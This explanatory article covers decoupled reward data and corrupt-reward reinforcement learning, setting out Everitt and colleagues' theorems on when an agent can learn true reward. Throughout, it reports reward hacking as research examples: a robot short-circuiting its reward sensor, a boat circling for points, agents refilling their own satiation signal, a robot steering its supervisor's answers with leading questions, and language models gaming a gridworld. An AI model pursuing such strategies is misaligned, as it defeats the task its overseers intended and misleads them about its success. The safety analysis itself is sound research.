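# Decoupled reward data and whether a reward predictor can infer utilities far from its training data

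## What is decoupled reward data, and what is it supposed to make possible?

Decoupled reward data is information about how good or bad one situation is that a learning program receives while in a different situation. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. Ordinarily, such a program learns what a situation is worth only by entering it. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) raised the possibility that decoupled data could remove this restriction, letting a program evaluate situations very unlike those in which its data arose. How far this is true depends on which meaning of "decoupled" is intended.

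### Agents, rewards and reward predictors

Suppose a robot, the "agent", has the job of keeping a house clean. At any moment the house is in some state: the robot is in the hallway, the kitchen floor is sticky, and a child is asleep upstairs. The robot takes an action, the house moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward, which Everitt and Hutter take to be a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. Because the robot cannot see the whole house from the hallway, their policies use the history of its actions and observations instead of the state. Here, "situation" means either a state or a history.

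A utility function assigns a value to a whole course of events. In reinforcement learning, that value is usually the sum of all rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its undiscounted value. The designers also have a utility function, which ranks the ways the household's life could go, and problems start when the robot's utilities differ from theirs.

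*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the sensor reads the maximum. The true reward of a situation is what the designers value in it, here a clean house. The observed reward is the number the robot receives. Any systematic difference between the two is corruption, whether it comes from a wet sensor, a mistaken evaluator or the robot's own interference. Corruption is a harder problem than noise because random errors cancel out over many readings, while readings taken in the shower are all wrong in the same direction.

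To measure what corruption costs, Everitt and colleagues use regret: how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy would have earned. If $G(\pi)$ is the total true reward that one expects from policy $\pi$ over a fixed number of steps, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G(\pi') - G(\pi).$$

Suppose the best available policy, steady cleaning, earns a true reward of 0.8 per step, and the robot instead spends 100 steps in the shower, where the true reward is 0. The robot observes a total reward of 100 but has no access to its regret, which is 80.

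Nobody can write down a formula for a clean and pleasant house, so the designers may let the robot learn one from reward data that a person supplies. A reward predictor is a model trained on this data to estimate the reward of a situation or history. It can be a neural network separate from the part of the robot that picks actions. The robot then looks for actions with high estimates. In Everitt and Hutter's set-up, the predictor keeps learning while the robot works, so the owner can correct it. If the robot sweeps dirt under the rug because a floor without visible dirt gets a high estimate, the owner can send data that lowers the estimate.

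The expression $RP(ao_{1:k} \mid d)$ denotes the predictor's output, where $ao_{1:k}$ is the history being judged, made up of actions $a$ and observations $o$ up to step $k$, and $d$ is the data on which the predictor has trained. This separates the events being evaluated from the evidence for evaluating them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which merges the two, is the special case in which each piece of data is a single number and the predictor just passes that number on as the reward for the current step.

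### Coupled and decoupled data

Suppose a robot is in the kitchen, and its owner looks around and presses a button that sends a score of 0.7 for the kitchen's current state. This score is coupled data because it describes only the situation the robot is in when it receives the score. A robot that learns only from coupled data has to visit the shower to get a score for it, and its wet sensor produces that score.

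Now the owner, still in the kitchen, remarks that running the vacuum cleaner in the nursery during the afternoon nap would be dreadful. The robot has never entered the nursery. The remark is decoupled data because it concerns a situation other than the one the robot is in when it receives the remark. That other situation may be in the past or the future, or may never happen. Everitt and Hutter describe decoupled data as informative about such situations "rather than primarily about the present situation". The word "primarily" makes decoupling a matter of degree, since the robot might also learn a little about the kitchen from a remark about the nursery.

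Several ways of teaching machines already supply data of this kind. Everitt and colleagues discuss three:

- In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person who knows the true reward and infers the reward from what the person does. If the owner turns left to the laundry when she could have turned right to the study, then whatever lies to the left is worth at least as much to her. Her turn is evidence about the places it leads to, and hardly any about the spot where she made it.
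- Learning values from stories uses novels, news reports and fairy tales, which can describe the value of any situation that someone can put into words.
- In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person from time to time sends a careful evaluation of some given situation.

A fourth format, which Everitt and Hutter add, is a person's choice between two past stretches of the agent's behaviour.

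They present decoupled reward data mainly as protection against false data. A predictor can learn in advance that a robot with its cameras covered is doing badly, even though the robot sees no dirt. It can withhold a high estimate from a room that looks spotless until data from another, trusted situation confirms the impression. It can also compare data about the same room received in different places, so that a fault in one place doesn't determine the estimate by itself. These uses depend on the data's format. Choices between past events can serve as confirmation but give no information about what lies ahead, while stories permit cross-checking in general. Everitt and colleagues had already formalized the cross-checking argument by defining decoupled feedback and proving a theorem on when it suffices to learn the true reward.

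### What Everitt and Hutter claimed in 2018

Section 5.6.3 of the 2018 report makes a claim about reach, which is separate from protection against false data. The claim responds to a problem with Everitt and Hutter's own proposal, the counterfactual reward function, which judges the agent's plans by the data that would have arrived under a default policy, a fixed way of acting that nobody has optimised for reward. The robot then gains nothing by steering its owner's feedback, but it also can no longer go and ask for specific information it lacks. If the default policy is to move slowly around the ground floor, all the hypothetical data comes from the ground floor, even when the plan being judged involves the roof. The designers can only hope that the default policy happens to reach places where it would find relevant data.

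Everitt and Hutter write that decoupled data "may allow" the reward predictor to infer the utility of situations "very different from the situations generating the training data". They add that a well-chosen default policy may raise the chance of encountering a sufficient variety of relevant data, and they suggest a knowledge-seeking or random policy.

The claim is hedged in the original, where it appears in a paragraph about a drawback, with no theorem or experiment to support it. It is easy to confuse with Statement 11 in the same report, the claim that sufficiently rich decoupled data makes it possible to infer the true utility function correctly even when some of the data is corrupt. Statement 11 rests on the 2017 theorem and concerns correcting false data. A robot could have every false score corrected and still have no data about the roof.

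The sentence can also be read in two ways. The robot hears about the nursery while standing in the hallway, so the hallway is the situation that generated the data, and the nursery is very different from it. On a modest reading, the predictor can put a value on the nursery. This almost follows from the definition of decoupled data, provided that the owner tells the truth and the predictor understands her. On an ambitious reading, the predictor can also put a value on the attic, which the robot has not visited and nobody has mentioned. Everitt and Hutter do not say which they mean. Their wish for a variety of relevant data fits the modest reading better. Yet a default policy that leaves gaps in the data is a serious drawback only if some gaps remain after everyone has spoken, and the predictor can fill those gaps only if the ambitious reading is true.

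The chapter ends with open questions, including how rich decoupled data must be for some of its protective uses, how to measure that richness, and how to design a sufficiently intelligent reward predictor.

The idea of decoupled feedback dates from the August 2017 paper, which was about corruption. The June 2018 report extended the idea from states to histories and reward predictors. In the available text of the report, section 5.5, which explains decoupled data, is unfinished. Two sentences break off in the middle, and one passage repeats several times almost word for word. The verbal definition therefore comes from a draft, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on its exact wording.

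According to a note on its title page, the whole report is superseded by *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019). That paper covers a narrower subject, how an agent might interfere with the process that produces its reward. A 2021 revision, which added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, uses the term "feedback on hypotheticals" and gives "decoupled feedback" as another name for it. "Hypotheticals" is the plainer word, but it fits the owner's remark about the nursery better than it fits a verdict on last Tuesday's vacuuming.

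Neither version settles whether a reward predictor can infer utilities far from its training data. In 2019, Everitt and Hutter identified as an obstacle that, in some cases, no amount of data can distinguish the truth from a rival hypothesis. They thought these cases might be worth revisiting. According to the revised version, methods against tampering still leave open how to specify a good reward function.

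### Three properties under one word

The term "decoupled" makes it easy to confuse three properties of reward data: which situation each piece of data is about, whose behaviour produced it (in particular, whether a reward-seeking agent influenced it), and whether the data as a whole determines the value of situations it doesn't cover. The robot's data can have any one of these properties without the other two.

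Suppose the robot stands in the hallway and asks its owner about the nursery, wording the question so that she has only one natural answer. Her answer is decoupled in the sense defined above, because it is about a room the robot is not in, but the robot's search for reward still shaped it. The answer also does not determine the value of the attic. Everitt and Hutter give a similar example of a suggestive question, in which a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils words its question so that its supervisor will answer "paperclips".

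Now suppose the manufacturer fixes a timetable for the first month. The robot spends ten minutes in each ground-floor room, in the same order every day, and the owner scores each room while the robot is in it. What the robot stands to gain has no effect on which rooms are scored or when. The data is still entirely coupled, because every score is about the room the robot is in at the time, and it again contains nothing about the attic. The timetable doesn't make the scores accurate either, since a sensor that fails in the shower will also fail there during scheduled visits.

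A single coupled score can determine the reward of rooms nobody has scored, if the designers already know enough about what the owner values. Suppose they know from another source that the owner cares only about dirt, and that the true reward of any room is $1 - w \times (\text{share of the floor that is dirty})$, where only the weight $w$ is unknown. The robot goes to the kitchen because it expects a high reward there. A quarter of the floor is dirty, and the owner correctly scores the room at 0.9, so $w$ is 0.4. The designers can now calculate the reward of any room in any house. An attic with a completely dirty floor has a reward of 0.6, although nobody has scored it. The attic's reward is identified, meaning that every hypothesis that fits the data gives it the same value.

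The robot could generalize from the kitchen to the attic because its designers knew the form of the reward function. If they had been wrong about that form and the owner had also minded noise, the same formula would have given an equally definite but wrong value of 1, the highest possible, for vacuuming a spotless nursery at nap time.

In the case Everitt and Hutter considered, the designers try to build in two of the three properties. The default policy keeps the agent's pursuit of reward from shaping the data, and using remarks, choices or stories makes the data about other situations. These measures don't guarantee that the data also determines the value of the attic. A person could write a full and honest page about every room on the ground floor before the robot was delivered, and two predictors could both fit every line of it yet predict different values for the attic.

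## Why can an agent that sees only its own reward fail to learn what is good?

A robot that learns only from its own reward signal can visit every room in a house, receive a reward in each, and still be unable to work out which rooms are good. Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 with a formal model in which rewards can be false.

### True reward, corruption and observed reward

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function and call the result a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a rule $C_s$ that turns the true reward into the number that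 reaches the agent:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In a kitchen with a working sensor, $C_s$ maps a true reward of 0.8 to an observed reward of 0.8. In the shower that short-circuits the sensor, $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1. The agent sees $\hat R$ but never $\dot R$ or $C$. It does know a class of processes that includes its own. This class contains every combination of transitions, true rewards and corruption that the agent has to regard as possible. The worst-case regret of a policy is its highest regret in any process in the class.

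In the model, the agent always knows which state it is in, the corruption function never changes, and the number of states is finite. Everitt and colleagues list relaxing each of these simplifications as an open problem.

In this formalism, a badly chosen measure corrupts reward just as a faulty sensor does. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The game counted the points correctly. But if the designers wanted the boat to win races, the points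 are the observed reward, the true reward in the lagoon is 0, and $C$ inflates the reward on that loop.

Capping the reward doesn't remove the problem. The shower reading is already capped at 1, and a false reading does harm as soon as it beats the best accurate one. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a similar result for agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agents received a satiation signal that they could refill themselves, and the signal's return was provably capped. In both tasks they ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. A modest penalty on refilling the signal got the agents to solve the task, but designers have to know which action to penalize.

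### States that only report on themselves

Ordinary reinforcement learning supplies only coupled data, so every state is what Everitt and colleagues call "self-observing". The robot can return to the shower a thousand times and read 1 every time. Its sensor works perfectly in the hallway, but there it measures only the hallway, so the robot can't use readings from elsewhere in the house to check the one in the shower.

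Everitt and colleagues give a two-state example. Suppose the house consists of a hallway and a shower, rewards are either 0 or 1, and the robot reads 0 in the hallway and 1 in the shower. Suppose it also knows that at most one of the two readings is false. Three possibilities remain:

- Both readings are right, and only the shower is good.
- The hallway reading is false, and both places are good.
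- The shower reading is false, and neither place is good.

The robot can rule out only a good hallway with a bad shower, because that would take two false readings. It therefore cannot learn the true rewards, though here it loses nothing by choosing the shower, which is at least as good as the hallway in all three remaining cases. On a finer scale of rewards, it can lose a lot. If the hallway reads 0.8 and the shower's reading is false, the robot may be giving up 0.8 per step for a shower worth nothing. A reading of the shower taken from the hallway would help, and Everitt and colleagues' positive theorem for decoupled data depends on such outside readings.

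### The No Free Lunch theorem

Theorem 11 covers the case in which the designers rule nothing out, so the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function on an evenly spaced scale of rewards from 0 to 1. For any starting state and any number of steps $t$, the worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half the largest regret that any policy could have in the class.

The proof pairs each process with a mirror image. Take any process $\mu$ with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption $C$, and define a second process $\mu^-$ with

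$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x).$$

Everything good in $\mu$ is bad in $\mu^-$, and the new corruption function undoes the change before the agent sees it:

$$C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The two processes therefore produce the same observations. A policy can respond only to what it observes, so it behaves identically in both. Any step with true reward $x$ in $\mu$ has true reward $1-x$ in $\mu^-$, so if the policy's expected total true reward over $t$ steps is $G$ in $\mu$, it is $t - G$ in $\mu^-$.

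Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in $\mu$. The highest total in the mirror image is $t - m$, because the worst policy in $\mu$ is the best one in $\mu^-$. The policy's regret is $M - G$ in $\mu$ and $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$ in $\mu^-$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, whatever the policy does, so one of them is at least half of $M - m$. Choosing $\mu$ to make $M - m$ as large as possible gives the theorem.

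Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between the kitchen and the shower, and observes a reward of 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. In one possible process, the kitchen is truly worth 1 and the shower 0. In the other, these values are reversed. If the robot spends 70 steps in the kitchen, its regret is 30 in the first process and 70 in the second. An even split gives a regret of 50 in both, and any other split gives a higher regret in one of them. A robot that distrusts the shower and bakes cakes instead could also be choosing wrongly, as Everitt and colleagues point out, because the cake reward may be the false one.

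With more rooms, the factor of one half understates how large the robot's regret can be. Suppose the robot gets the same reading in each of ten rooms. Some room will get at most a tenth of its expected steps, and the class contains a process in which that room is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0. The robot's regret over 100 steps is then at least 90, the same as it would get by choosing rooms at random.

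Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because observed reward has no connection to true reward if any corruption function is possible. They take the theorem as a reason to state precisely what that connection is supposed to be.

### Few false readings in an easy environment

Theorem 16 adds two assumptions that should help the agent. The first limits corruption. The designers have made some states safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the lab, and at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The second makes the environment easy, in that the agent can reach any state from any other and stay there, and high rewards are common. For any threshold $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states may have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them have a true reward of at least one half. Everitt and colleagues concede that agents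 rarely have this much control outside toy problems, but a negative result is stronger if it holds even when they do.

They also considered assuming that observed reward is always within some small $\varepsilon$ of true reward. An agent that maximises observed reward would then lose at most $2\varepsilon$ of true reward per step. But this assumption would exclude the shower and lagoon examples, where an agent observes a high reward and the true reward is 0.

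The theorem concerns two idealised agents. One maximises expected observed reward, and simple algorithms such as Q-learning with a table of values converge to this behaviour. The other is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which gives each process in the class a probability. It updates these probabilities as readings come in and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward, using a reading of 1 only as evidence about the true reward. There is a class satisfying both assumptions in which each agent's worst-case regret, averaged over time, approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of risky states.

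With six risky rooms, that is 5/6 per step. Suppose the robot can move to any room in one step, and its readings rise from 1/6 in room 1 to 1 in room 6. The table shows three sets of true rewards that would produce these readings, each with at most two rooms corrupt.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 | Room 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
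| True reward, no room corrupt | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward, rooms 1 and 6 corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| True reward, rooms 1 and 5 corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The agent that maximises observed reward settles in room 6. If rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt, it gets 1/6 per step forever, while room 1 would have given it 1. The Bayesian agent may have a prior that treats a perfect reading as a likely fault, so that it prefers room 5 after looking at every room, but then it loses 5/6 per step if rooms 1 and 5 are corrupt. Whichever room the agent prefers, the class contains a process with the same readings in which that room is worth 1/6 and another is worth 1.

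Further observation can't rescue the Bayesian agent. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing data $D$ are

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

All three hypotheses in the table predict the same readings, so the first fraction on the right is 1. If the robot starts out thinking it 99 times more likely that no room is corrupt than that rooms 1 and 6 are, it will still think so after a million steps. Updating eliminates hypotheses that predict different readings, so the robot's preference among the rest comes entirely from its prior.

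The result depends on several conditions:

- **The class has to contain the damaging alternatives.** If the designers could tell the robot that room 6 has a working sensor, the second hypothesis would drop out.
- **At least two rooms may be corrupt.** Lowering room 6 to 1/6 and changing nothing else would leave two of the six rooms below 0.3, which is too many for an easy environment. The second false reading, in room 1, hides a good room that makes up for the loss.
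- **The safe states offer no refuge.** In the proof they all have the lowest reward, because Everitt and colleagues thought that good safe states would make the problem too easy.
- **The Bayesian agent's prior has to produce a favourite.** It must give every process in the class some probability, and in at least one process it must lead the agent, after visiting every room, to expect strictly more true reward from one room than from any other. Some very uniform priors produce ties instead, but these are exceptional: in non-trivial classes the priors that meet the condition have measure 1.

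### From the worst case to typical environments

The figure of 5/6 is the regret in the worst process in the class, regardless of how often a robot will meet it. Suppose every sensor works in 99 percent of houses, rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt in the other 1 percent, and the Bayesian agent's prior matches these frequencies. The agent goes to room 6 in every house, and its average regret across houses is $0.01 \times 5/6$, or about 0.008 per step. By definition, this agent does as well as possible on average according to its own prior. The theorem shows that no prior of the kind it covers protects the agent in every environment, but the agent can still perform well in most of them.

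Even if corrupt states are rare, an agent that searches for high reward is likely to find them. Suppose one room in a thousand, chosen at random, has a sensor stuck at 1, and all correct readings are lower. A robot that picks a room at random has a 0.1 percent chance of ending up there, but one that explores the whole house and picks the highest reading always will. In the lagoon and shower examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which Everitt and colleagues note would be very unlikely if corruption fell on states at random. They ran Q-learning on a small grid with one corrupt tile, where the observed reward was 1 and the true reward was 0. After a million steps, the agent's average observed reward was about 0.92 and its average true reward was about 0.03 or less, even when the grid had four tiles with a true reward of 0.9. To counter this selection effect, they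 use quantilisation, which picks at random among many options with high observed reward.

Whether the agent can learn also depends heavily on how corruption is spread over time. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reviews work in which an adversary has a fixed total budget for falsifying losses and transitions. It reports that an agent can keep its regret over $K$ episodes to the order of $\sqrt{K}$ plus the budget, so its average regret shrinks towards zero if the budget stays fixed. A shower that gives a false reading in every episode would need a budget that grows in proportion to $K$, and the bound would then no longer guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero.

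*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers rewards that are each false with probability $\varepsilon$. Its proof, like that of Theorem 11, uses two environments that no learner can tell apart, but the worst-case error it establishes is only of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This result is much milder because most readings in any given state are correct, whereas every reading in the shower is false.

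Assumptions about the true reward can help even when every false reading is permanent. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that true reward changes gradually between nearby states, while corrupt readings differ sharply from those around them. In one of the paper's grids, the true reward falls in steps of 1 from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, but two corner cells with a true reward of 6 read 11. One of these corners is next to a cell that reads 7. A difference of 4 over a distance of 1 violates the smoothness assumption, so at least one of the two readings must be false.

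Their algorithm ranks cells by how badly they conflict with the others and marks the ones that conflict most as corrupt until no conflicts remain. It then gives each marked cell the lowest reward that the unmarked cells allow. For these corners, that is the correct value, 6. An ordinary PPO agent averaged an observed reward of 73 but a true reward of 48. With the algorithm, the agent reached a true reward of 64, as much as an agent trained on the true rewards, though it took 57,000 episodes instead of about 31,000.

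The robot in this grid still receives only coupled data, so Theorem 11 doesn't make such data useless in general. The designers' assumption about distance lets one cell's reading count as evidence against another's. They have to get that assumption right, and some true rewards change abruptly. Vacuuming the nursery just before the child wakes up is much worse than doing so just after, so a designer who treated these two situations as close together would be building in a mistake.

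An agent may also bring knowledge from elsewhere. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test environments with a visible reward function and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. They acknowledge that judging an agent by a function it never observes can seem unfair, but argue that real situations are likely to be like this. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these environments into text for language models and left the objective and the reward structure out of the prompts. In their version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells and averaged 12.66 on the hidden measure, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.42.

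This is weaker evidence about false reward than it appears, because the model that completed laps also had the higher observed reward, 24.07 against 9.43, so moving back and forth was a poor strategy by either measure. But Çağatan and Zhao conclude from the models' play that capable models can infer the task from the layout of the grid, which a learner that knew only its reward readings could not do. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its goal was to complete laps, its average on the hidden measure rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

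## When can decoupled data reveal the true reward?

Everitt and colleagues extended their model so that an agent in one state can also receive reports about the reward in another. They proved that the agent can learn the whole true reward function if only a limited number of states produce false reports and the agent can observe every state's reward from enough different states.

### Reports from one state about another

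In the ordinary model, a robot in state $s$ receives one number, the observed reward of $s$. Definition 17 in the 2017 paper replaces this number with a pair:

$$\langle s', \hat R_s(s') \rangle.$$

The first entry is a randomly drawn state $s'$, which may or may not be the robot's current state $s$. The second entry is the reward of $s'$ as reported to the robot in $s$, or # if the robot cannot observe that reward from $s$. A robot in the kitchen might receive ⟨nursery, 0.2⟩ at one step, ⟨kitchen, 0.7⟩ at the next and ⟨attic, #⟩ after that.

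The nursery has one true reward, $\dot R(\text{nursery})$, but the robot can receive a different report of it in each room. Corruption is now any mismatch between $\hat R_s(s')$, the reward reported in state $s$ for state $s'$, and the true reward $\dot R(s')$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every report about another state is blank.

Everitt and colleagues represent this as an observation graph, with a dot for each state and an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ whenever the robot can observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each dot has one arrow, which loops back to itself. With decoupled data, arrows run between different dots, and the number of arrows into the nursery is the number of states from which the robot can observe the nursery's reward.

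The table shows where the usual sources of reward data fall on this graph. The row on comparisons of past behaviour comes from Everitt and Hutter, and the other rows come from Everitt and colleagues.

| Source | Where the robot can receive the data | Situations the data informs about |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward signal | Every state | That state only |
| Demonstrations in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | Wherever the robot sees the person act | States that the person's action could lead to within a few steps |
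| Comparisons of past behaviour | Any later situation in which a person compares two episodes | Episodes that are already over |
| Stories | Wherever the robot can hear or read one | Anything describable, whether past, present or future |
| Occasional careful evaluations | Wherever the evaluation reaches the robot, including a lab | Whatever situation the person evaluates |

Some of these sources fit the definition only roughly. Definition 17 uses numerical rewards, but a demonstration or comparison is evidence about which of two things is better. If the owner prefers Tuesday's cleaning to Wednesday's, the rewards for the two cleanings could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 0.1. Everitt and colleagues also worked out the arrows for CIRL by informal reasoning, and they list a general method for this as an open problem.

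### Two rooms that report on each other

Example 18 returns to the house with only a hallway and a shower, where every reward is 0 or 1 and the robot knows that at most one room is corrupt. A corrupt room is now one in which the robot may receive false reports about any room. Suppose the robot hears in each room that the hallway is worth 0 and the shower 1. For each possible pair of true rewards, the table shows which rooms would have to be corrupt to produce these reports.

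| True reward of hallway, shower | Corrupt rooms, if each room reports only on itself | Corrupt rooms, if each room reports on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | None | None |
| 0, 0 | Shower | Both |
| 1, 1 | Hallway | Both |
| 1, 0 | Both | Both |

As before, coupled data rules out only the last row. Decoupled data also rules out the two middle rows. If both rooms were worth 0, for instance, the robot would have heard a false report about the shower in both places. Only one hypothesis remains, so the robot can conclude that the shower really is good.

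The conclusion holds only if the reports agree. If the robot had heard in the hallway that the shower was worth 0 and in the shower that it was worth 1, it would know that one of the two rooms was corrupt but not which. To be sure of an answer whatever it hears, the robot needs a report from a third room.

### The conditions for learning every reward

Decoupled data doesn't help unless the designers rule out some kinds of corruption. Everitt and colleagues note that their No Free Lunch theorem (Theorem 11) still applies, because an agent can't distinguish a house with no corrupt rooms from one in which every room is corrupt and all the false reports agree. They therefore keep their earlier assumption that some states are known to be safe and at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. Under Assumption 12′, which adapts this limit to decoupled data, every report the agent receives in an uncorrupted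 state is either correct or blank, whichever state the report is about.

Theorem 19 then gives a condition that has to hold for every state $s'$. The robot must be able to observe the reward of $s'$ either

- from at least one safe state, or
- from more than $2q$ states.

The theorem also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. If these conditions hold, the robot can explore in a way that lets it learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps.

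The proof takes one state at a time. If the robot hears about the nursery in a safe state, that report is correct by assumption, and the robot can ignore other reports about the nursery. If it hears about the nursery in more than $2q$ states, at most $q$ of those reports are false, so more than $q$ are correct. The correct reports all give the nursery's one true reward, so the most common number is the true one. The robot only has to visit enough states and wait in each until it has heard about every state.

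Suppose the robot knows that at most two rooms are corrupt ($q = 2$), and it observes the shower's reward from the kitchen, hallway, laundry, study and shower. The true reward is 0, but the study and the shower are corrupt. In the worst case, both give the same false value, so the robot observes 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. It can infer that the true reward is 0, because a reward of 1 would require three corrupt rooms. Without the laundry, it would observe 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two corrupt rooms could explain a true reward of either 0 or 1.

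More than $2q$ vantage points are enough whatever the reports are, but the robot sometimes needs fewer. Once $q + 1$ reports agree, at least one of them comes from an uncorrupted room, so the shared number is correct. This is why two rooms were enough in Example 18.

Everitt and colleagues mention that slightly weaker conditions would also suffice if the robot identified corrupt states as it went and excluded them. In the five-room example, the vote about the shower shows that the study and the shower are corrupt. With $q = 2$, no other room can be corrupt, so the robot can believe a single report about the attic that it receives in the kitchen.

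Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to each source of data. A reward signal that gives information only about the current state meets the condition only if there is no corruption. CIRL often provides too few vantage points, because a demonstration is evidence only about places near the person. Stories can meet the $2q$ condition, since they can describe any state and a robot can hear them in many places. Careful evaluations can meet the safe-state condition if the robot receives them in a lab that the designers have checked. Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluations solve the problem of faulty sensors "under reasonably realistic assumptions", while ordinary reward signals and CIRL probably do not.

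### How long learning takes

The exploration policy in the proof is a random walk. Let $D$ be the diameter of the environment, the largest expected number of steps between any two states when the robot takes the best route. For any target state, some policy gets there in at most $D$ steps on average. By Markov's inequality, that policy arrives within $2D$ steps at least half the time. A robot that picks uniformly at random among $|A|$ actions matches that policy's choices for $2D$ steps with probability $1/|A|^{2D}$. Each stretch of $2D$ steps therefore brings the robot to the target state with probability at least $1/(2|A|^{2D})$, so the expected time to reach it is at most $4D|A|^{2D}$ steps.

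On arrival, the robot hears about a particular state with probability $1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, so the expected wait grows by a factor of $|S|$. The robot has to cover $|S|^2$ combinations of where it is and what it hears about. The total expected time is at most

$$N = 4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3.$$

For a house with 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 3, this gives $4 \times 3 \times 4^6 \times 10^3$, or about 49 million steps, which would take about 19 months at one step per second. Doubling the diameter to 6 raises the bound to about 400 billion steps.

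These numbers show that learning is possible, but they are a poor guide to how long a sensible robot would need. If the robot already knew its way around the same house, it could go straight to each room and return until it had heard about every state, which would take fewer than 4,000 steps on average. If it could also stay in a lab where it hears about all 10 states, it would need only about 29 steps. It would never have to enter the shower, a large practical advantage of decoupled data when the states to be learned about are dangerous.

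A robot could also save time by choosing which states it hears about. In Definition 17 that choice is random, but Mancuso and colleagues consider a supervisor whom the robot can ask for the true reward of any state, at a cost. Their smoothness assumption puts upper and lower limits on the reward of each suspect state, which together bound the robot's regret. They propose that the robot ask the question whose answer would lower this bound the most, but leave testing the idea to future work.

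### From knowing the reward to acting well

Theorem 20 shows that, under the conditions of Theorem 19, the regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step approaches zero. Theorem 16 showed that the same agent could lose 5/6 of the reward per step forever. The agent reasons the same way in both theorems but has better data in Theorem 20.

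To prove this, Everitt and colleagues construct a second policy for comparison. It walks at random until it has learned the rewards and then switches to UCRL2, an existing algorithm with a proven limit on regret in environments without corruption. The walk costs at most $N$ units of reward, because the robot can lose at most 1 per step. Over $t$ steps, the total regret is at most

$$N + c\,D\,|S|\sqrt{t\,|A| \log t} + \sqrt{t},$$

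where $c$ is a constant of about 42. Every term grows more slowly than $t$. By definition, the Bayesian agent has the lowest average regret when each environment counts in proportion to its prior probability. If its regret grew in proportion to time in even one environment, its average would eventually exceed that of the comparison policy, which is a contradiction.

The guarantee also takes many steps to become useful. For the house with 10 states, it puts the comparison policy's average regret below 0.1 only after about 16 billion steps. The guarantee for the Bayesian agent is weaker, because the limit on its regret in an environment is divided by that environment's prior probability. If the agent initially gave the true environment a probability of one in a million, the limit is a million times higher. The agent's average regret still approaches zero, but a badly chosen prior can delay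 this for a very long time.

### False reports that follow the robot everywhere

Under Assumption 12′, corruption depends on where the robot receives a report. This fits a sensor that works in the kitchen but fails in the shower, where the fault affects every report the robot receives.

The assumption doesn't suit a mistaken owner. Suppose she thinks a kitchen floor mopped with bleach deserves a reward of 0.9, because she likes the smell and doesn't know that the bleach is ruining the wood. The true reward is 0.1. She tells the robot 0.9 in the kitchen, the hallway, the laundry, the study and the shower. Under the assumption, all five rooms are corrupt, so $q$ must be at least 5 and the robot needs more than 10 vantage points. But she would also say 0.9 in the additional rooms. Returning the robot to the lab doesn't help either, because checking the lab's equipment doesn't correct her mistake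 about the bleach.

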